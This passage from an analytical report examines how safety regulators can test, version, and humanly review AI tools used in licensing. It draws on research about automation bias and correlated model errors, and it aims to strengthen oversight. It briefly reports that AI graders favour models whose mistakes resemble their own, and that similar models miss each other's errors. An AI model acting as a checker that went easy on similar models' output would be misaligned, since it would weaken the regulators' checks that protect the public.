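Neither set of rules describes in detail how to replace one version of a tool with another. Suppose a regulator uses software that reads applications for pressure equipment and reports whether a required fatigue test is missing. The vendor wants to replace version 7 with version 8. A careful agency would do the following:

1. It fixes the version. The contract forbids the vendor to change the model, its standing instructions or its document search until the agency accepts a new release. Otherwise the agency may test one system and use another.
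2. It keeps a private test set of past applications for which experts have agreed on the right answers. The vendor never sees these cases.
3. It writes down the acceptance threshold before anyone runs the test. For example, version 8 must miss fewer than 1% of missing fatigue tests and raise no more false alarms than version 7. The official who is accountable for licensing signs this threshold, because it determines how many dangerous omissions the agency will tolerate.
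4. It runs both versions in parallel on new applications. Reviewers see only the output of version 7, while experts examine the cases where the two disagree.
5. It keeps version 7 ready for a rollback and decides in advance what would trigger one, such as two confirmed misses in a month.
6. It stores each input and output, together with the version number and the documents the tool retrieved.

The agency keeps its test cases secret for the same reason that a device company has to keep its test scans from the people who train the model. An apparent copy of M-25-21, published by the ACLU (2025), includes a similar warning about training on validation data. The problem is particular to regulators in one respect: many of their past decisions are public, so a commercial model may have been trained on both the application and the outcome. The agency can instead test the model on recent or confidential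 cases, or change the details of old ones.

Scientists who use these tools commonly test them against known answers. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming who models heat in nuclear fuel, told Cowboy State Daily that her group tests AI tools on calculations it has already done. She began to trust one tool when it reached the same results as her students.

Parallel running takes little expert time because experts need to review only the applications on which the versions disagree. If the versions agree on 970 of 1,000 applications, the experts have 30 to examine. But both versions may make the same mistake. If both fail to detect that an applicant tested the wrong alloy, they agree and no expert reviews the application. The agency should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where the versions agree.

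Rollback can fail for reasons outside the agency's control. After February 2026, the FDA could not have planned to return to Claude permanently, however badly Gemini performed. Vendors also retire old models, and an agency that uses a model on the vendor's computers has no copy of its own. A contract can require the vendor to keep the old version running for a year, but as a last resort the agency needs reviewers who can do the work without the tool.

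American records law does not guarantee the sixth step. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. Outputs are likely records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. A log that a reviewer keeps only for her own convenience and does not use to make decisions is likely a personal file. The software is a record if the agency created or significantly modified it, so an ordinary commercial model generally would not be one. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reported on the guidance in August.

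Even when an exchange with the tool is a record, the National Archives may allow the agency to destroy it once staff have produced the next document. That is reasonable for a draft press release but would be unwise for a licence, because the agency may have to defend the decision in court. A safety regulator should keep more than the guidance requires, at least until the time for appeals has passed.

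### How many test cases an agency needs

A tool that makes no mistakes in 20 test cases may still make a mistake in one case out of ten. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the agency needs enough cases to make this chance no more than 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

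To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below 1%, the agency needs to test it on 299 cases without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If the tool fails once, the agency needs 473 cases to support the claim of less than 1%, and if it fails twice, 628.

These numbers are hard to reach. In the example, the agency can measure how often the software overlooks a missing fatigue test only by using applications that really lack one. If 5% of past applications lacked it, the agency would have to search nearly 6,000 of them to find 299. Few regulators have that many, and a nuclear regulator that licenses a handful of reactors in a decade doesn't. Staff can instead delete the test from complete applications, but real omissions are often less obvious. For example, an applicant may include a fatigue test of the wrong part, or refer to an appendix that contains something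 else.

The test cases also have to resemble the agency's current work. A good result on 299 applications for adult heart valves does not support a claim about children's valves, which would need 299 cases of their own. Asking the tool the same question ten times is useful because it shows how often the answers contradict each other, but it does not produce ten independent cases.

Good tools can fail a test that requires a perfect score. If the software's true error rate is 0.5%, well within the limit of 1%, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake, so the agency would reject most updates of that quality. The agency could instead use a larger test that allows a few failures, as long as it sets the number allowed beforehand. If it repeats the test whenever it dislikes the result, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

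An error rate that sounds low for a single answer can be too high for a licensing decision that relies on many answers. Suppose a reviewer asks the tool 200 questions about each application, and 1% of the answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 87% of applications will have at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.99^200). At an error rate of 0.1%, about 18% will.

The 2,995 cases would be expensive to prepare. At half an hour each, they would take one expert about nine months. But an agency can reuse a well-protected test set for many updates and share the cost with regulators that face similar questions. It can also limit the larger test to errors that could kill someone and accept weaker evidence for the rest.

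### Applications that AI helped to write

A private test set of past applications is also limited because applicants mostly wrote them without AI, and applicants are now changing how they write. The best-known example is a 2026 US Energy Department experiment in which AI drafted a 208-page licence application in a day. FedScoop lists two national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar as partners alongside the NRC. Rian Bahran, a senior official at the department, said the technology could transform how industry prepares submissions "while upholding the highest standards of safety and compliance".

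The department's figures for the time saved do not show how many mistakes the draft contained or how long an expert would need to find them. The NRC could learn from its involvement where such drafts go wrong, but its reviewers will have to judge the results of a method that the agency itself worked on.

Companies are already using AI before the results of experiments are in. Cowboy State Daily reported that Bill Gates, the founder of the reactor company TerraPower, said during an October 2026 tour of its Wyoming site that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to deal with paperwork such as NRC permits.

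Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, object to this use of language models. They argue that an operator writes a safety case to work out what could go wrong, compare ways of preventing it and show that it understands and controls the risk, so producing documents is not the purpose of licensing. If a model writes the argument, the operator may have a safety case without understanding the risk.

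Suppose an engineer has to explain why a reactor stays safe if a pump fails. While writing, she notices that the backup pump draws power from the same switchboard as the main pump, and she changes the design. If a model wrote the explanation instead, it might fluently describe two redundant pumps, and she might approve it because each sentence is true. The document would look much the same even though nobody had noticed the shared switchboard.

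Guerra and Khlaaf also cite a 2025 NASA report by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write appropriate safety arguments or parts of them. Graydon and Lehman also found no studies that compared the cost of different ways of producing such arguments or measured how automation affects the people who supervise it. They doubted that training a model on more safety documents would solve the problem, because similar-sounding text would not contain new knowledge about how an argument could be wrong.

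Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's other evidence is out of date. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude models answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. Models have improved a great deal since, and an application tool that works from supplied documents does a different task from a model that answers from memory. But their argument about understanding would apply even to a model that never made a mistake, because the operator has to run the plant after the model has finished writing.

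Developers do not seem to have answered this argument directly. They usually say that the model only drafts and experts remain in charge. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships, describes the drafts as "ready for review and refinement", in a passage that Guerra and Khlaaf quote. Jackson Harter of the Idaho National Laboratory, who has built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's reactor, gave Cowboy State Daily a fuller defence. He said that AI can do perhaps 70% to 90% of a draft, that the expert "really [has] to examine it" and remains responsible, and that the time saved can be spent developing and testing safety measures.

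This is a good answer for the kind of work the Energy Department tried. Its team converted an existing safety analysis into the form of an application, so the software did not have to discover the hazards, and few engineers learn much about a reactor from reformatting text. The answer is weaker when the model proposes the hazards or the argument itself. De Sousa Oliveira, who uses these tools in her own research, told the newspaper that she would not want students to use them while learning, because they need to see what the process looks like. A company might have the same problem if its engineers have never written a safety argument without a model.

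People can also write a safety case without understanding the hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case, which contractors had recently completed, had missed the dangers that led to the loss. He concluded that most of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the exercise as paperwork. The Nimrod case supports Guerra and Khlaaf's view of what a safety case is for, but it also shows that knowing who wrote a safety case isn't enough for a regulator to tell whether anyone understood the hazard. The regulator can ask the applicant's engineers to defend the argument in person, without the model.

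### Mistakes that models share

If an applicant uses a model to write an application and the regulator uses a similar model to check it, the second model may miss the first one's errors because both have the same weaknesses. Suppose that 5% of submissions contain a serious error, whether a person or a model wrote them, and that the regulator's model misses 10% of the errors people make but 60% of those a similar model makes. It would let through five flawed submissions in every 1,000 written by people, and 30 in every 1,000 written by the similar model.

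If the agency's private test set contained only applications written by people, it would not reveal this problem. The checker would find 90% of the errors and pass, but drift would lower its performance as applicants switched to writing with AI. The agency can check for this by adding AI-written applications with known errors to the test set.

Research suggests that different models do tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated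 errors even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern, in which models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Language models used to grade other models' answers also tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own. A regulator's checker might be too lenient towards text from a similar model.

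Both studies relied largely on standard test questions, and neither examined safety documents, so the 60% figure in the worked example is an assumption. The models tested are also old. But if errors become more similar as models improve, newer models would not remove the problem, even though they would make fewer errors.

Engineers met this difficulty long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same missile-defence program. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than if their failures had been independent. The students had found the same parts of the problem hard. Models trained on much the same text could easily fail on the same cases too.

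In nuclear licensing, the applicant and the regulator might use models from the same company. The NRC's SimplifAI uses an OpenAI model, and Guerra and Khlaaf describe a Microsoft proposal in which an OpenAI model helps with a licence application. In medicine, the law firm Skadden advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing them.

That advice is sensible and should reduce the number of errors that reach the FDA, but it would also make the FDA's own check less useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions contain an error, and applicants use the same model as the FDA. The model finds 45 of the errors and the applicants correct them. When the FDA runs the model on the remaining five, it will probably miss most of them again, so the second check adds almost nothing. If the FDA treated the two checks as independent, it would expect the second to catch 90% of the remaining errors.

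Adding more models may help less than it seems to, because they may miss the same errors. Suppose one checker misses 10% of errors, and 0.5% of submissions get through with an error. If a second checker also missed 10%, independently of the first, the two together would miss 1%, and 0.05% of submissions would get through with an error. If the second checker instead missed 80% of the errors that the first had missed, 0.4% would get through. An agency can measure the combined miss rate by planting errors and counting those that both checkers miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

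A check that does not use a language model is likely to be more independent than a second language model. Conventional software can recalculate a pressure margin from the raw data or check against a fixed list that every required test report is present. An engineer who has not seen the model's summary can study a random sample of applications from the beginning. She will have blind spots too, but they are less likely to match those of the model that wrote the application.

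## When human review finds errors and when it does not

Agencies often present human review of a tool's output as their main protection against its mistakes, but it works only under certain conditions. An engineer who reads an application without the model's summary may find what the model missed, but most reviewers will start from the summary and decide whether to accept it. A reviewer who overturns too many correct outputs can also leave the agency with more errors than the tool made.

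### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a tool condenses a 3,000-page application for a chemical plant into ten pages and concludes that the pressure-relief system meets the rules. Reviewing that conclusion is meaningful if the reviewer could discover that it is wrong and change it.

To do this, she needs information that the tool did not select, because the ten pages it selected can be consistent and still leave out a failed test. She has to know about relief valves and the tool's usual mistakes. If her manager expects twelve such reviews in a six-hour day, she has half an hour for each, enough to read the summary and open a few of the pages it cites. She also needs authority to reject the conclusion before the agency acts on it.

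Agencies can easily overlook the last condition, that the reviewer has a reason to disagree. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a two-page memo, she will probably agree more often than the evidence warrants. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

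Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see the need and has enough control to act. They warn that a poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, a position known as a moral crumple zone. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a harder test to meet than those lawmakers have mostly set.

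### The European and British tests

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it in any particular case and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate for police, border or asylum work.

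Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the act names. The provider must make people aware of it, but the bias also depends on motivation and organization, which the deployer (whoever uses the system) controls. Deployers have only a separate duty to assign competent people. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

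Article 14 is among the rules for high-risk AI systems postponed to December 2027 or later, and it may never apply to the tools that most regulators use themselves.

The British test depends on what the reviewer does in each case, but it is not yet final. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. Its *Technology* list of planned guidance gives winter 2026 for the final version, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

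The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria for human review. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organization should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

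If the reviewer does not meet these criteria, a decision on someone's licence or penalty counts as solely automated and needs the safeguards in the Data (Use and Access) Act. One safeguard is a review after the decision by someone who can change it, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls human intervention. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, points out that organizations used to have a reason to involve people before the decision, because this kept them outside a general prohibition. The new law removes that reason for most data.

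The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes evidence that managers using recruitment software studied the high scorers but rubber-stamped the rejection of the low scorers. Most employers told the ICO that the software only supported decisions, because managers chose the candidates. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score only glanced at the "red" candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

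A safety reviewer would probably do the opposite, studying the applications that a tool marks red because they look dangerous and glancing at the green ones, which include any hazards the tool has missed. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation considers AI most suitable for lower-risk tasks such as triaging applications and checking them for missing information. But mistakes in those tasks are hard to notice, because nobody has much reason to open a file that the tool has marked complete.

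An agency could meet the European or the British test without knowing how many errors its reviewers find. Similarly, according to Shoosmiths, an Austrian court recently accepted that staff were really involved without relying on a measured error rate. The controls that persuaded it included training, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping and a right to independent review.

### Automation bias and complacency

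The standard account of why reviewers miss errors is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Complacency means watching a usually reliable system too little to notice its failures, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice despite other evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If they are right, making reviewers aware of the bias, as the AI Act requires, will not help much.

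In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in students who ran a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events on their gauges, while students with an aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though it contradicted gauges they knew to be reliable.

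Airline pilots made similar errors in a simulation that Mosier, Skitka and others described in 1998. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. Most later remembered a confirming sign that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports that she checked the pump data may therefore have read only the tool's statement about it. An agency that wants reliable evidence of her review should record which documents she opens while she works.

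Accountability seems to reduce these errors if people take it seriously. Telling the pilots that they would have to justify their performance had no clear effect, but pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. In another experiment, run by Skitka's group in 2000, students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance also made fewer of these errors. A regulator that holds reviewers accountable only for meeting deadlines should not expect the same benefit.

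Software that restricts a reviewer's choices can also make her feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of the six possible actions available. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who had only one option felt less morally responsible than the others, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference.

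The participants were not experts, nothing real was at stake, and the researchers measured how responsible people felt rather than how carefully they checked. An official with months to consider a licence might feel differently. Still, all the participants could reject every option, and they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A licence reviewer who can only approve a tool's draft or send the whole file back to the start similarly has no useful way to reject the draft. The reviewer's screen should let her correct one finding and leave the rest.

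### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects experts. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

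These radiologists had the expertise, the original image and the power to disagree. A licence reviewer who sees only a summary is in a weaker position. In other ways her work is easier than the experiment, because no agency would knowingly use a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, and she can consult a colleague or question the applicant. Inspectors are better protected than the radiologists or the reviewer, because they can see for themselves that a valve has rusted shut, whatever score the plant received. They can still make omission errors if they look only where the tool directs them.

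*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a broader review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. This shortfall came mainly from decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better.

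An agency should therefore measure its reviewers and its tool separately on the same cases before deciding which should check the other. The average result of the experiments is a poor guide to any particular tool, because they date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly involved short tasks.

Explanations do not reliably help reviewers find errors. Vaccaro and her colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to the combined performance of people and AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people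 estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had more to take in. Readable models have the other advantages Rudin claims for them, but an agency should not assume that they make errors easier to spot.

Explanations can help if they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. People followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. For a licence reviewer, a citation that opens the application at the right line should have a similar effect. A chart of attributions would not, because she would need a separate analysis to check it.

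### Studies of officials at work

Few researchers have studied reviewers at regulators. One of the closest examples is *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2024), in which Hyunjin Kim, Edward Glaeser and colleagues followed a pilot at an inspections department. Two models, one simple and one more sophisticated, recommended where inspectors should go. Both predicted substantially better than the existing method, but the department's decisions did not improve because inspectors often rejected good recommendations, the reverse of automation bias. They did so partly to serve the department's other goals, but the overrides did not improve outcomes.

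Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also found little sign of automation bias among officials. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), they gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants advice that conflicted with other evidence. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This does not show that they were good at spotting bad advice. The study also took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made the participants unusually wary.

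The most encouraging study comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers also had the caller's account and county records, so they did not depend on the score to understand the family's situation. Inspectors have similar independent evidence, which people who read only summaries lack.

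There seems to be no published study of how often licence reviewers at a safety regulator catch a tool's errors. Until there is one, an agency that claims its reviewers catch mistakes has to measure this itself.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, each of which states whether a test report meets the rules, and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also overturns 5% of the correct outputs:

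- She misses 20 × 0.5 = 10 errors.
- She overturns 980 × 0.05 = 49 correct outputs.
- After her review, 10 + 49 = 59 results are wrong.

Without her, 20 would have been wrong. For review to reduce the number of errors, the ones she catches must outnumber the ones she adds. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those she catches and *f* the share of correct outputs she overturns, this requires

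*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

In this example the limit is 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1%. Even if she caught every error, it would be only about 2%. The limit also falls as the tool improves. If only two outputs in 1,000 were wrong and she caught one of them, she could overturn no more than about 0.1% of the correct ones.

The assumed 5% is not especially pessimistic. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists misclassified about a fifth of the mammograms on which the advice was correct, although classifying a mammogram leaves more room for disagreement than many document checks do.

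The remedy is to treat the reviewer's disagreement as a doubt and send the output to a second reviewer before anyone reverses it. In the example, the first reviewer doubts 59 outputs, of which 10 are wrong and 49 are right. If the second reviewer judges 90% of each group correctly, she confirms nine of the ten errors and wrongly reverses about five correct outputs. About 16 results are then wrong: the ten errors the first reviewer missed, one the second missed and the five new ones. The agency does 59 extra checks and ends up with fewer errors than the 20 the tool made. However, the second reviewer must be right about 83% of the time to keep the total from exceeding 20, which may be difficult because the doubtful outputs are likely to include the hardest cases.

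These figures treat all errors as equally serious, but a safety regulator should not. Suppose the tool marked all 1,000 test reports as adequate, and a reviewer who disagrees only asks the applicant for more information. She then finds ten inadequate reports and sends 49 unnecessary letters, which would be a good result if one of the ten concerned a pressure vessel. If the tool had instead flagged problems in all 1,000, her 49 mistakes would be real problems that she had dismissed. An agency could therefore let one reviewer ask for more evidence but require a second check before anyone dismisses a warning.

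### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared what they expected of people with the evidence on what people can do. His argument has two steps:

1. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight that these policies assign to them. They follow wrong advice, override right advice, and do not reliably improve when they receive explanations.
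2. Policies that require review nevertheless make a flawed tool look safe. Agencies can therefore adopt tools that they could not otherwise defend, and both vendors and agencies can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

The Office of Personnel Management exempts AI summaries that an official checks against the record. A safety regulator could claim the same exemption without measuring how well its reviewers check the summaries.

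Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The agency could go ahead only after the public or its elected representatives had reviewed and approved this justification.

If the first step of Green's argument is that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, the Allegheny study is good evidence against it, because experienced staff with their own information did resist wrong scores. But the study fits well with his remedy, since a county with such results would have the evidence he asks for.

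In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people in automated systems can have roles besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, treating those affected with dignity or slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to specify which role they intend. An official who signs a licence refusal may be needed to give reasons, even if she does not make the result more accurate. This is right, but it doesn't justify an agency in citing the same official as proof that errors get caught.

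Approval by elected representatives is the weakest part of Green's proposal. Robodebt was government policy, and elected ministers defended it for years. A vote on every update would also be slow, and few legislators could judge an error rate for reading fatigue tests. They would do better to approve the tool's role and a maximum error rate, and let the agency approve individual versions. The work of Gaube and colleagues supports this kind of division, since they treat correcting single outputs, monitoring the system over time and enforcing the rules as separate tasks, usually for different people.

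None of these replies refutes Green's demand for evidence that review is effective. An agency that wants to rely on review instead of a better-tested tool should show that its own reviewers, with their actual workload, find enough errors.

### Designs that may improve review

In one design, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the tool's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others meant to make people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Among 199 participants, the three designs, taken together, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply showing explanations did. But participants liked them less, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

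In a less favourable study of experts, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who first committed to a provisional diagnosis were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing first therefore protects against wrong advice, but it can also make reviewers keep their own mistakes, and it may discourage the second opinion that makes disagreement useful. An agency should get that second opinion automatically whenever a reviewer disagrees with the AI. Committing first suits an inspector, who can note her impression of a plant in a minute before she sees its score. A licence reviewer cannot judge 3,000 pages in advance, but she could read a few critical sections before opening the summary.

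Another option is to plant known errors among the tool's outputs, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). The radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers mixed into their normal workload, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half the cases showed cancer. A reviewer whose tool is wrong once in 50 outputs faces the same difficulty.

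Airport security services already use software that adds images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. This keeps threats from seeming rare and shows how many each screener finds. Planting errors in documents should work for reviewers too, but the evidence comes from searching images. People who expect more targets may also raise more false alarms, so planted errors could lead reviewers to overturn more correct outputs. Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The agency also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

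In a blind second review, another person judges the case without knowing the first conclusion. Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011). They compared examiners' independent answers on the same prints and found that a second examiner would have detected all the false matches and most of the missed ones. A check that is not blind can fail, as one did after the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. An FBI examiner wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Colleagues who knew of the match confirmed it, and the FBI arrested Mayfield before the Spanish police matched the print to another man.

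Fingerprint examiners work from the same images, just as two reviewers of one application would work from the same material, so this result should apply fairly well to them. But the second reviewer must not see the tool's answer either, since both reviewers could otherwise follow the same wrong advice. If the agency sends her only disputed cases, she will know that someone objected to each one. Mixing in some undisputed cases keeps her from knowing which ones drew an objection, but it adds work.

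Override logs are the cheapest of these designs, but they are mainly useful for measurement, and there is little evidence that keeping them makes reviewers more careful. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. Consistent agreement is suspicious only over many cases. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 outputs contain no errors, so a reviewer who accepts all 50 may have done nothing wrong. For 500 outputs, the chance is less than one in 10,000, so a reviewer who accepts them all has almost certainly let errors through.

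No one can tell from the log which overrides were right, so someone has to follow up a sample of overrides and agreements. Managers should not set a target for overrides. A reviewer who thinks she must disagree with 5% of outputs to look independent will produce close to the 59 errors in the example. The Ministry for Regulation recommends that regulators periodically review how their reviewers engage with AI as well as how the AI performs. An agency could do this before a tool goes into service by giving its reviewers a normal week's files, with known errors in some of the summaries, and counting the errors they miss and the correct outputs they overturn.

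## The skills, staffing and procedures a regulator needs

To test reviewers with planted errors, an agency needs an engineer who can write a believable error, a statistician who knows how many errors to plant, and a manager who will act on a bad result. One person can rarely do all of this. If an agency leaves it to a single "AI team", the team may have nobody who can recognize a dangerous omission.

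### Which skills belong to which role

Reviewers mainly need domain judgement. If a summary leaves out a vessel's fatigue test, nothing on the page looks wrong, and only a reviewer who knows that this kind of vessel needs the test will ask for it. Reviewers should also know which mistakes their tool tends to make, but they don't have to know how engineers train a language model.

A small technical team should handle statistics and software, including testing new versions and keeping the logs. Suppose a tool is tested 100 times on whether it notices a missing fatigue test, and it fails once. A manager may conclude that the tool misses 1% of them, but a statistician would point out that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%. The team still needs the reviewers to say what the right answers were and which mistakes could hurt someone.

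The accountable decision-maker needs to know the tool's limits well enough to question the staff about them. She can ask what the tool did in the case at hand, what it got wrong in tests, and which findings would stand without its output. She should not sign a decision if all of its findings depend on that output.

Auditors have to work outside the team that bought the tool, because that team's reputation depends on the purchase. Their main skill is reconstructing old decisions. An auditor might pick 20 closed files, try to trace each finding to a page of evidence, and report any she can't trace to the agency's board or an inspector general.

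### The British and New Zealand plans

In its 2024 strategy, the CAA proposed a central "AI Strategy & Portfolio Hub" and planned to set up the first parts in 2025/26. The hub would advise the whole authority on both its own tools and the aviation industry's. A "community of practice" of staff who keep their ordinary jobs would connect the hub to departments such as the safety group. This is a sensible way to share a few specialists while leaving domain judgement with the people who already have it.

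The CAA also wants every custom-built tool to have a named owner, which would give an outsider with a complaint a specific person to ask for. The owner manages the tool's risks, reviews the risk assessment at least once a year, answers challenges and retires the tool when it is no longer useful.

The plan is weaker on audit. Owners review their own tools, and the chief information officer owns the strategy while the information department develops the software. The hub is supposed to both promote and oversee AI throughout the authority, which makes it a poor judge of whether to scrap a tool. The CAA intends to assure its board that it follows its AI principles, but someone outside the hub and the information department should check those assurances.

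It is unclear whether the hub exists. The CAA's *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter from its chair to three ministers dated 9 February, reports an internal review of the AI strategy but does not mention the hub. The CAA's web page about AI lists staff training and "governance frameworks" but does not mention the hub either.

*Responsible AI in Action* (2026), the New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's guidance for regulators, recommends a governance group that monitors staff capability and confidence as well as the tool's performance. It also recommends that contracts give the agency audit rights and that regulatory staff be involved in purchases, because they know what a bad decision looks like in practice.

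The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* summary, a shorter version for leaders, advises that role-specific training matters more than general AI training. But it gives a single list of things all staff must understand, so each regulator has to divide the list among roles itself. The most useful item requires that people can make and defend decisions independently of what the AI suggests. An agency can test this by asking a reviewer to work through a file without the AI tool.

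### The experts who have left

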